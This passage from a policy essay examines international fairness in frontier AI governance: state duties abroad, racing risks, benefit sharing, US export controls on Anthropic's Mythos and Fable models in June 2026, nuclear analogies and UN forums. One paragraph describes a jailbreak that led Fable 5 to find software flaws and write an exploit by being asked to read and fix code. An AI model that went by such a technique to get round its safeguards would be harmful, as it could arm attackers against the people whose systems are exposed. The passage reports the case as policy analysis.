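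The first approach gives an idea of the smallest acceptable share. Suppose a woman in Malawi can expect to live another 40 years, and frontier AI adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill her right away. The added risk shortens her expected life by 0.4 years, or almost five months. If AI also brought medicine that added a year to her life, she would be better off overall. If the medicine reached only rich countries, she would bear the risk without any benefit. She could also complain if she gained six months and people elsewhere gained ten years at the same risk.

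No payment after a catastrophe could compensate the people it killed. States that do not build AI must therefore receive any share of its benefits before the harm occurs, and their say in decisions about AI matters more the worse the possible harm is.

Even if a government's first duty is to its own citizens, as it could argue against Premise 3, that duty does not permit it to endanger others. A mother may feed her child before a stranger's, but she may not test a dangerous medicine on the stranger's child to see whether it is safe for her own. Nagel similarly thinks that states have a right to be left alone only if they do not harm others, and that basic rights against violence hold everywhere.

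Security carries some weight under Premise 3. A state facing an imminent AI-assisted attack would have a strong reason to develop defences, even at some risk to others. If its work also protected an ally such as Japan, the ally would share the benefit, which is one of the justifications under Premise 2. That justification would not extend to countries left unprotected.

Statists can accept much of this argument. None of the philosophers discussed here was writing about AI, so the answers in the table are inferences from their theories.

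| Duty of a state that develops frontier AI | Nagel's statism | Cosmopolitanism |
|---|---|---|
| Take care not to cause serious harm abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Warn foreigners whom its AI has put in danger | Yes, since everyone has a duty of rescue and a warning costs little | Yes |
| Compensate foreigners for serious harm | Yes; citizens must contribute when their society has done such harm | Yes |
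| Consult other governments about grave risks | Probably, to avoid violating basic rights, but without giving them a vote | Yes, and some would add a vote |
| Share AI's wealth to make people's prospects more equal | No, once basic humanitarian needs are met | Yes, in most versions |

People disagree most about the last row. Even a government that rejects global equality has no good reason to keep quiet when its companies' AI agents break into a foreign hospital's computer systems.

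### When racing is the lesser evil

A government might concede that its AI programme endangers other countries but say that stopping would endanger them more. If a reckless or tyrannical state would otherwise win the AI race, continuing to compete could be the lesser evil. Critics cannot dismiss this defence as selfishness, because the government is appealing to the interests of people abroad as well as to national security.

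Being safer than the rival is not enough to make the defence work, because racing can still raise the total risk. In an example with invented numbers, if state A holds back, its rival B has a 50% chance of building superintelligence, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it succeeds. The total risk is 10%. If A races, one of the two is certain to succeed, and A has a 60% chance of winning. A's project carries an 8% risk, but the pressure to hurry raises B's to 30%. The total risk rises to 16.8% (60% of 8% plus 40% of 30%), even though A is much more careful than B.

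With these numbers, racing reduces the risk of catastrophe only if B would have more than an 84% chance of succeeding when A held back. Counting domination by B as a further harm would lower that threshold. But a third country might also fear domination by A, and counting that would raise the threshold again. A cannot settle this fairly on its own, since it benefits from the answer that favours racing. It should at least show other governments why it expects B to go ahead and why negotiation would not stop B.

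Someone who justifiably chooses a lesser evil can still owe compensation to those harmed. In a well-known example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the damage. Similarly, a state that was right to race to build AI might owe compensation to a country its AI harmed. The comparison is imperfect because the cabin's owner gains nothing from the break-in, whereas a justified race makes third countries safer overall. This benefit weakens their claim to a share of the profits but not their claim to warnings and evidence.

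Two rival states may also each say, sincerely, that they are racing to build AI only because the other is. Together they still expose everyone else to a risk that neither wants to impose. The people exposed have a complaint against both states, just as a village downstream of two polluting factories has a complaint against both owners, even if each would install a filter as soon as the other did.

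This does not mean that one state must stop alone, since that could leave third countries worse off if its rival went on to build a more dangerous system. Third countries can instead demand a serious effort to end the race. A state that races only because of its rival should be willing to announce what would make it stop, offer a mutual halt and let others help to check compliance. If it refused such a halt because it wanted to be first, it could no longer use its rival as an excuse. Bessent's talk of winning after the Shenzhen meeting suggests a wish to be first that might well persist even if China offered to stop.

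### A pause that preserves the gap

A worldwide pause would test the argument differently. If all states agreed to stop training more capable models, and the agreement worked, the risk would fall for everyone and Premise 1 would lose much of its force. But American and Chinese companies would keep the best models and the income from them, and the agreement would bar anyone else from overtaking them.

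Nagel would not regard the remaining gap as unjust in itself. A cosmopolitan would, but might support the pause anyway, because the worst-off would also suffer in a catastrophe and a race could widen the gap further. The cosmopolitan would then ask for changes to the pause so that it reduced the danger without making today's ranking of states permanent.

A pause would also create a new reason to give other states a say, because they would have to enforce it against their own companies and researchers, whereas in a race they only live with the results. The leading powers would be asking for their active cooperation, which is close to what gives citizens a claim on their state in Nagel's theory. Nagel would probably still distinguish a treaty from a state, since a country can refuse to sign, but that freedom means less if the country would lose its supply of chips by refusing.

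The terms of the pause could make it more or less fair. A worldwide cap on the computation used in training would restrict the leaders first and leave others room to catch up. A cap at California's threshold, for example, would probably not have stopped Mistral AI or Cohere from training their models. Freezing each country's stock of AI chips would be much harsher, because the United States would keep its large majority and Malawi would keep almost nothing.

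Pausing AI development would also harm some people, such as patients who would die before a later model helped to find a cure. But existing models could do much more in places that hardly use them. A pause that came with affordable access to those models could narrow the gap in use between states, even if the gap in development remained. It would partly address the fear of "gatekeeping" that Pakistan's foreign minister expressed at the Security Council.

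### Sharing the benefits

Governments already support benefit sharing in principle. Anthony and colleagues note that more than 100 countries co-sponsored a US-proposed UN General Assembly resolution that stresses the equitable distribution of AI's benefits across all nations. The resolution is not binding and does not specify what countries should receive.

| Benefit | How it could work | What it requires | Danger of spreading harmful capability |
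|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies pay part of very large profits into a fund | A binding promise and a trustworthy fund | Low |
| Services | Poorer countries get cheap access to models over the internet | Electricity, connections and models that suit local needs | Moderate, since the provider can cut off a user |
| Capability | Countries receive chips, model weights and training | Skilled staff and secure data centres | High for the most dangerous models |

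The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that were extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Companies give up little by making this promise, because such profits may never arrive. For the same reason, the promise is a weak justification for putting people abroad at risk, since they would bear the danger from the start and might receive nothing.

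Services could help sooner if they work where people need them. In Tanzania, where more than 95% of roads are partially paved dirt roads, the government wanted to use AI to prioritise road maintenance. Anthony and colleagues explain that existing algorithms, trained on smooth American and European roads, performed badly. The government and a group of researchers had to label their own data and train an algorithm from scratch. AI tools that recognise pest-infected crops have been more successful, reportedly saving Tanzanian smallholders $100 million.

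A chatbot is of little use to someone who cannot read or get online. Okolo and Raji cite estimates that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten, and that 37% of people in Africa use the internet. They favour both redistributing resources and giving these countries a real part in governance. In its 2024 AI strategy, the African Union likewise calls for infrastructure, skills and research capacity, which would let African countries build some systems themselves.

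Countries that receive only services remain dependent on the provider. Anthony and colleagues warn of lock-in, where a foreign company ties a country to its technology and to unfavourable terms for sharing data. A government in that position might hesitate to complain about that company's dangerous model. Receiving benefits can therefore weaken a country's say unless the agreement also protects its right to object and to change suppliers.

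Sharing capability would reduce this dependence, but it could also spread danger. In the 1950s the United States began helping other countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes through its Atoms for Peace programme. India obtained a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States on the understanding that it would use them peacefully. In 1974 it tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from that reactor. An AI model's weights would be harder to control than a reactor, because a recipient can copy them in hours and the supplier cannot take them back.

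Much useful AI would not help anyone make a weapon. A tool that spots crop disease does not need an expert virologist's skills, so a supplier could share it freely while guarding models that have those skills. Chips are more difficult because the same data centre can serve farmers or train a model that helps make weapons. A supplier could require inspections and secure storage in return for chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

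The sharing of influenza viruses is a precedent for this kind of bargain. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed on a framework in which countries share samples and manufacturers contribute money, vaccines or other benefits. Under a similar AI agreement, suppliers could offer computing power and models in return for incident reports and secure data centres. The bargain would be fair only if the recipients helped set the security conditions. A supplier that set them alone could exclude a competitor by calling it unsafe, and a poor country would have little chance of proving otherwise.

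## When security controls decide who gets access

The influenza agreement gives countries something in return for cooperating against a shared danger, but nonproliferation, which keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading, often does not. Many of these capabilities are also useful, so a government that decides who may have one also decides which countries can defend themselves with it and which can profit from it. Pakistan's warning about "gatekeeping" concerned this second effect.

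In software security, for example, an AI model that finds flaws in code can help a bank to repair them or a criminal to exploit them. Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding such flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations an early version, Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The organisations used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

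How much a country is harmed by being left out depends on who else has the model. If no attacker has anything comparable, a country without it is no easier to attack than before. It also gains when others repair software that it shares, and Malawi's ministries use many of the same programs as Germany's. But nobody abroad has much reason to check the code of Barbados's new payment system. If attackers steal the model or build one as capable, the countries that never had it are the worst off, because their systems still have the kinds of flaws that others have repaired in theirs. Excluded states therefore have a strong interest in whether a control works, as well as in whether it is fair.

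### Eighteen days in June 2026

In early June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. At this stage Anthropic, in consultation with the US government, was choosing who could defend themselves with its best model, and each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a partial list of the countries: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. India is the only developing country on the list, which includes no African, Latin American or Caribbean country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was also due to join.

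On 9 June Anthropic released two newer products built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either product. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

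Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Lutnick's order did not name Mythos Preview, so some foreign partners may have kept access to that older version.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic described these organisations as American. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, as Anthropic was still working with the government on 30 June to restore it to its international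 partners.

OpenAI met a similar obstacle. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the government had approved each by name. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request, and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". The government later lifted this limit too.

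A request of this kind is hard to refuse. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary system, according to S&P Global (2026).

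In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the US government on standards for future releases and inform it of malicious activity. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes these terms from Lutnick's letter. They include no promise to warn other governments, so if Anthropic found someone using Fable 5 to attack a Kenyan bank, these terms would commit it to telling the US government but not the Kenyan government.

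### The reasons and the evidence

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) noted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, said that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

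That evidence concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, essentially by asking it to read code and fix the problems. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese intelligence officers did not need Fable 5 to produce that exploit.

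Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to sell it again, so an independent check would be more credible. The government may also have had other worries. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, mentions work on "undisclosed risks" during the suspension, and Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation. He also said it had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive. However, Anthropic reports that the government's AI testing centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

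Politics may have contributed to the order. Earlier in the year the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But the request to OpenAI suggests the government was more widely concerned about models of this strength. Foreign governments could not tell how much each motive mattered, because the order came in a private letter without a published assessment.

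The legal grounds were narrower than the order. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other was a rule about military intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick used this rule against foreign nationals of every country. It also doubts that letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights. The law firm Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

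IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, objects that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by threat. The order covered a nurse in Lyon but not an American cybercriminal. A government could reply that nationality is a quick test in an emergency, when nobody can vet millions of users overnight. However, Anthropic could not apply even that test, so Americans lost access as well.

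A short, broad stop can be justified when officials have found a grave danger and need time to study it. People abroad could reasonably accept that, since they would also suffer from an attack. They have stronger grounds to object that, after two weeks of study, the government restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first, without explaining to a French hospital or an Indian bank with similar security why they should wait longer.

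### How other governments reacted

European politicians mostly saw the order as proof of their countries' dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, said that a nation that relies on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* quotes him along with Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, who complained that British hospitals had lost a model they were piloting. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so such pilots cannot have got far, but a cut-off after three years of use would do much more damage.

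The European Commission was more measured. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the problem a shared challenge and said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. That principle would not help a country that Washington does not count as a partner.

The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, wrote that the order had made the "kill switch", a foreign power's ability to turn off a service remotely, a reality. It listed earlier cases, such as Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, but considered this one a significant further step. The council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warned that AI might change from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource that a few actors control. The IAPP commentary rejects the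 kill-switch reading and treats the shutdown as a security problem that needs better governance. The shutdown did affect Americans too and ended in under three weeks, but European governments had no part in ending it. Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the matter through negotiations, and the lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes came from one of Anthropic's customers.

A longer cut-off is worrying because of the scale involved. Fortune (2026) cites EU figures that put the foreign share of the bloc's digital products and infrastructure at over 80%, and reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers.

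### Sorting countries by their chips

The United States had already tried a more systematic way of deciding who gets advanced AI. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers for AI chip exports. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect refusal. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and approved data-centre companies could get more.

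A country's tier depended on its alliance with the United States and the risk that chips would leak to China, not on its need or population. India and Estonia had the same basic allowance, which came to about one chip for every 29,000 people in India and more than one for every 30 in Estonia. The rule also split the EU, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one.

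The limit hardly mattered for the poorest countries, because they could not have afforded enough chips to reach it. At around $30,000 a chip, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, or about a tenth of Malawi's annual GDP. The tiers mainly restrained countries such as India, Poland and Saudi Arabia, which could pay for large data centres but were not in the top group.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. No new list of tiers replaced it. Older rules still require licences for advanced chips going to China and more than 40 other countries, and officials decide many of the important cases one at a time. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorised large sales to one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi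 Arabia. In January 2026 it began considering some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. The department also sends private letters to individual exporters, a practice that Just Security says was fairly regular for chips before Lutnick applied it to Anthropic.

| Control | Who is sorted | Main criterion | How those left out can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, early June 2026 | Organisations | The developer's choice and its security requirements | Persuade the company |
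| Chip tiers, January 2025 | Countries | Alliance and risk of leakage to China | Sign an agreement with Washington |
| Chip licences since May 2025 | Countries, then buyers | Officials' judgement of each case | Negotiate |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Individuals | Nationality | Have the developer apply for a licence |
| Letter of 26 June 2026 | Organisations | Approval by the US government | Get onto the list |

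Ending the tiers helped Poland and India, which no longer faced a ceiling. But under the tiers, governments could read the rule, see where they stood and object in public before it took effect, which the later methods don't allow. Case-by-case negotiation favours countries with something to offer, such as the Gulf monarchies with their money and electricity. A country that the US turns down may never learn what would have changed the decision.

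### Would a nuclear bargain work for AI?

The French council observed in June that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons were multiplying. Developing countries had made the same comparison when expressing their fears during the UN's digital negotiations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known case of states formally accepting unequal access to a dangerous technology, so its terms are worth comparing with those of AI controls.

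The treaty defines its five nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members that have it to help. Article VI commits every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

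The five have kept the second promise only in part. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, but all five still have arsenals and none has set a date for giving them up. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built its own bomb. Even so, nearly every other state joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Many of them evidently preferred an unequal treaty to more nuclear-armed neighbours.

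In an AI version, other states would promise not to train or release models above some level of danger, and would open large data centres to inspection. The counterpart to Article IV could be affordable access to safer models and computing power for hospitals, schools and farms. Disarmament is harder to translate. The leading AI powers could promise to delete their most dangerous models, but nobody could be sure they had not kept a copy. They could also promise to stop building more dangerous ones, which would be the pause discussed earlier.

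A third option is to let the restrictions expire. The leading powers would agree to end a control once independent testers found a model's safeguards good enough, or once comparable models were freely available elsewhere. The June episode suggests this could work, since the US government lifted its order after Anthropic trained a better filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the government both set the test and judged the result. The promise would not be worth much to other states unless someone else set the test or judged the result.

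Other states would also want a promise that the leading powers would not use the restricted models against them. The five nuclear states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made limited pledges not to use nuclear weapons against members that have none. A similar pledge for AI would be important because a government with sole use of a model like Mythos could break into the networks of countries that had agreed to do without it. The pledge would also be hard to enforce because spying, unlike a nuclear attack, can go unnoticed.

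The comparison with nuclear technology fails in several ways, first because civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, whereas weapons usually need about 90%, so a country can give up the bomb and still generate nuclear power. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, are the same model with different safeguards, and a country that gives up the ability to find flaws in software also gives up part of its defence.

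Nuclear technology also changes slowly, and a test explosion is still as hard to carry out as it was in 1968. In AI, a capability that only one company has this year may be cheap in two years, so any fixed threshold would soon restrict harmless models or miss dangerous ones. A state's promise not to build a technology is also valuable only if the state could build it. Sweden and Switzerland both studied nuclear weapons before they joined the treaty, so their signatures were valuable. Few states could build a frontier model now, so most have little to renounce and would have to bargain with something else.

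The most basic difference is consent. The treaty's members signed it and can leave on three months' notice. Lutnick's order applied to people in nearly every country, and none of their governments had agreed to it or received anything in exchange.

There is also disagreement about whether the danger is comparable to that of nuclear weapons. No government in 1968 doubted that those weapons worked, but the French council argues that large technology companies exaggerate the danger of AI so that only a few firms may hold the best models. The argument does not fit well with what happened in June, when Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed for wider release against the government's wishes, although Anthropic had itself kept Mythos to selected partners. The 10,000 flaws are evidence that the capability is real, but the number comes from the company that sells the model.

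### Carnegie's four futures

How much exclusion will matter depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best models are ahead of those that anyone can get cheaply or for free. Together they give four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

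In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a few develop systems that others cannot easily copy. They learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips partly through export controls. Washington then has the motive and the means to withhold the best models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the beginnings of this in the events of June. They expect that allies might get access for some government agencies, while the public would get very little.

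Judging by their names, the other three scenarios seem to cover slow progress with a large gap (Tiered Access), fast progress with a small gap (Transform or Die), and slow progress with a small gap (Adopt for Advantage).

Suppose freely available models are *l* months behind the best models, whose capability doubles every *d* months. The best models are then 2<sup>*l*/*d*</sup> times as capable as the freely available ones. The table uses invented values for the lag (6 or 12 months) and the doubling time (4 or 12 months).

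| Scenario | Doubling time | Lag | Best model compared with free ones | Likely effect of being cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | 4 months | 12 months | 8 times as capable | Severe, with no good substitute |
| Transform or Die | 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 times | Painful, though a fairly good substitute exists |
| Tiered Access | 12 months | 12 months | 2 times | Moderate, with time to adapt |
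| Adopt for Advantage | 12 months | 6 months | 1.4 times | Small for most uses |

The table shows why a country cannot judge its position from the lag alone. The same 12-month lag would leave it four times as far behind the best model if progress were fast. However, a single measure of "capability" is crude, because a model twice as good at finding software flaws may be no better at teaching children to read.

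Exclusion hurts most in Chokepoint World, and states with no place in the supply chain would be least able to avoid it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise middle powers to secure one, which they think would be valuable in almost every future. The Netherlands has a place in the chain, but Malawi has no obvious way to get one. Malawi might also do badly in Transform or Die, even without export controls. Good models would be cheap, but Malawi would lack the electricity, computers and trained staff to use them.

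*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends aligning with one of the AI superpowers, among other approaches. The June order shows the risk of relying on that alone, since it applied to Japanese and German users just as it did to Chinese ones. Leicht would prefer a group of allied democracies to build its own frontier models, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. Even if the money were well spent, another small group would then have the power to decide who else gets access.

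### What open-weight models can replace

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the models. These models are the most direct protection against a cut-off, because a supplier cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The French council warns that the US government could disable an American service even if it ran in a data centre on French soil. The same data centre could keep running an open-weight model after any dispute. Local researchers could also inspect the model and retrain it in their own language.

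This protects what a country already has but does not guarantee the next version, since a company can stop publishing weights at any time. Governments may also restrict publication. The French council reports growing distrust in Washington of open-weight models, and a debate in Congress that could lead to limits on sharing them.

The quality of future open-weight models may depend on distillation too. The council thinks Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek almost certainly used it to catch up with American ones, and says Fable 5 slowed itself down when it detected attempts to distill it. If American companies block distillation, open-weight models could fall further behind, which would move the world towards Chokepoint World when other states most needed an alternative.

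Running a large model for a whole country also takes many chips. A government that replaced an American service with a free model would still depend on American chip designs, and on the US government's permission to buy them if its country needed a licence. If the best free models were Chinese, it would also depend on Chinese companies. Having several suppliers is better than having one, but the government would still depend on foreign companies.

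For routine work such as translation, office software and most medical questions, a model some months behind the frontier is probably good enough. Cyber defence is different, because a defender needs to find a flaw before an attacker with a better model does. Publishing the weights of a model like Mythos would not solve this. Criminals could remove its safeguards, nobody could recall it, and a hospital with two technicians would take longer to repair its systems than a gang would take to search them for flaws. It would be safer to give incident response teams in every region early, supervised access over the internet, and to release the weights, if at all, only after the teams have had time to make repairs. Many low-income countries would first need funding for such a team.

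## What it means for a state to be represented

If some incident response teams were to get early access to a dangerous model, someone would have to choose which teams got it and in what order. Most governments would want to be represented in that choice, but "represented" can mean several things. A government can attend a meeting, speak at it, vote, have its own experts on the body that weighs the evidence, see the evidence for itself, or influence the result from outside. Many states can do some of these things but not others.

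| Form of representation | A state that has it | What that state lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Kenya, whose diplomats can watch public meetings of the UN Security Council | The right to speak there without an invitation |
| Speech | The Holy See, an observer that addresses the UN General Assembly | A vote |
| A vote | Any of the 153 or more General Assembly members with no citizen on the UN's scientific panel on AI | An expert on the body that assesses the evidence |
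| Experts | Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models | Secure access to new American models |
| Access to models and what tests of them reveal | Sweden, where companies and researchers can use American models | A say in how developers train and release them |
| Influence without a seat | Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | Membership of the UN |

The British institute is among the most experienced testers of frontier models. Yet until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving it early access to new models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The US government could presumably impose the block again.

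Uppsala University (2026) gives the example of Sweden, which cannot build frontier models on its own. The best cyber tools available to Europe come from a private company under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. Better access would ease that dependence, but it would not address the danger that developers lose control of a model. For that, Sweden would need a say in training, oversight and the pace of development.

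A state's influence also depends on when it joins. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, helped to negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Schwab and colleagues report that five of them were Latin American and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee that wrote the treaty in 2025, after the text was finished. They can now attend meetings, but others may urge them to sign a treaty they did not help to write.

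A state's vote matters only as much as the decision it helps to make. Barbados and China each have one vote in the General Assembly, but most of the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any permanent member can veto a decision that all the others support.

### Forty scientists for 193 governments

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, which should inform policy without telling governments what to do. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

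Governments had a limited part in choosing the members. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. Under the rules, membership should be balanced by region and between men and women, and no more than two members may share a nationality. US nationals can therefore hold at most 5% of the seats, despite their country's computing power.

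The panel has only 40 seats, so even if every member came from a different country, 153 of the UN's 193 member states would have no citizen on it. Panel members also serve in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan scientist on the panel does not speak for the Kenyan government.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against it, arguing that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. The defeat had little effect on the United States, because the panel cannot make American companies hand over test results. Other states gained a source of advice that Washington did not control, but no new access to the evidence those companies hold.

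The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The brief includes a detailed account of the July attack on Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres encouraged frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel. Their engagement matters because the panel depends on what such organisations publish or volunteer. In November the panel turned to the capacity of poorer countries and the weakness of safeguards in some languages, so it has addressed development alongside extreme risk.

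The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments a larger role. They nominate its authors and approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later. Line-by-line approval is also slow and lets an oil exporter bargain over individual sentences. The AI panel's scientists can write faster and more freely, but a government that dislikes a brief can more easily say it never agreed to the contents.

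### A forum that everyone can attend

The Global Dialogue is for governments, but companies, academics and civil society groups also take part. It met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, after consultations on several continents. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a Center on International Cooperation commentary by Joris de Mooij, calls it one of the few places where all countries can discuss AI on formally equal terms.

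States take part in the Dialogue on equal terms, but each has little time to speak. If all 193 UN members spoke for five minutes each, they would need about 16 hours, most of a two-day meeting. The Dialogue also cannot make binding rules. Its first session ended with an 18-page summary, published on 8 September, that the two chairs wrote on their own authority. Governments did not vote on it, so those that disliked a passage had no need to block it, and its supporters cannot claim that the others accepted it.

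The chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, probably had more influence than any other participant because they decided which points counted as common ground. Neither country hosts a frontier developer. One point that stood out in their summary was protecting children from harm by AI. Part of its appeal may be that governments can agree on it without settling who controls the most capable models.

The next session takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. De Mooij expects the new chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas, and thinks that whether wide participation leads to political agreement will depend on the months between the sessions. He also notes that the UN's claim to legitimacy rests on including everyone, but that doing so tends to limit an agreement to what the most reluctant government will accept.

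Guterres has said that 111 countries had not taken part in such discussions before. In 2024, a UN advisory body made a similar count across seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that 118 states, mainly in the Global South, had joined none of them, while only seven states had joined them all. The number may be somewhat lower now because of the later summits in Paris and New Delhi.

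Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. The members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024. Most of the 111 could take part in both. But they were absent from the smaller forums where rich countries wrote most of the principles on frontier AI.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

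President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway took a different route and gathered a coalition. They launched their Call at the UN on 21 September 2026. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
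2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

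The second demand would help a country such as Malawi most, because shared incident reports would reach governments that have no other way to learn of a breach. The first demand leaves open who would make testing mandatory, because it is addressed to companies rather than to the governments that could require testing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The Call also does not ask anyone to slow down.

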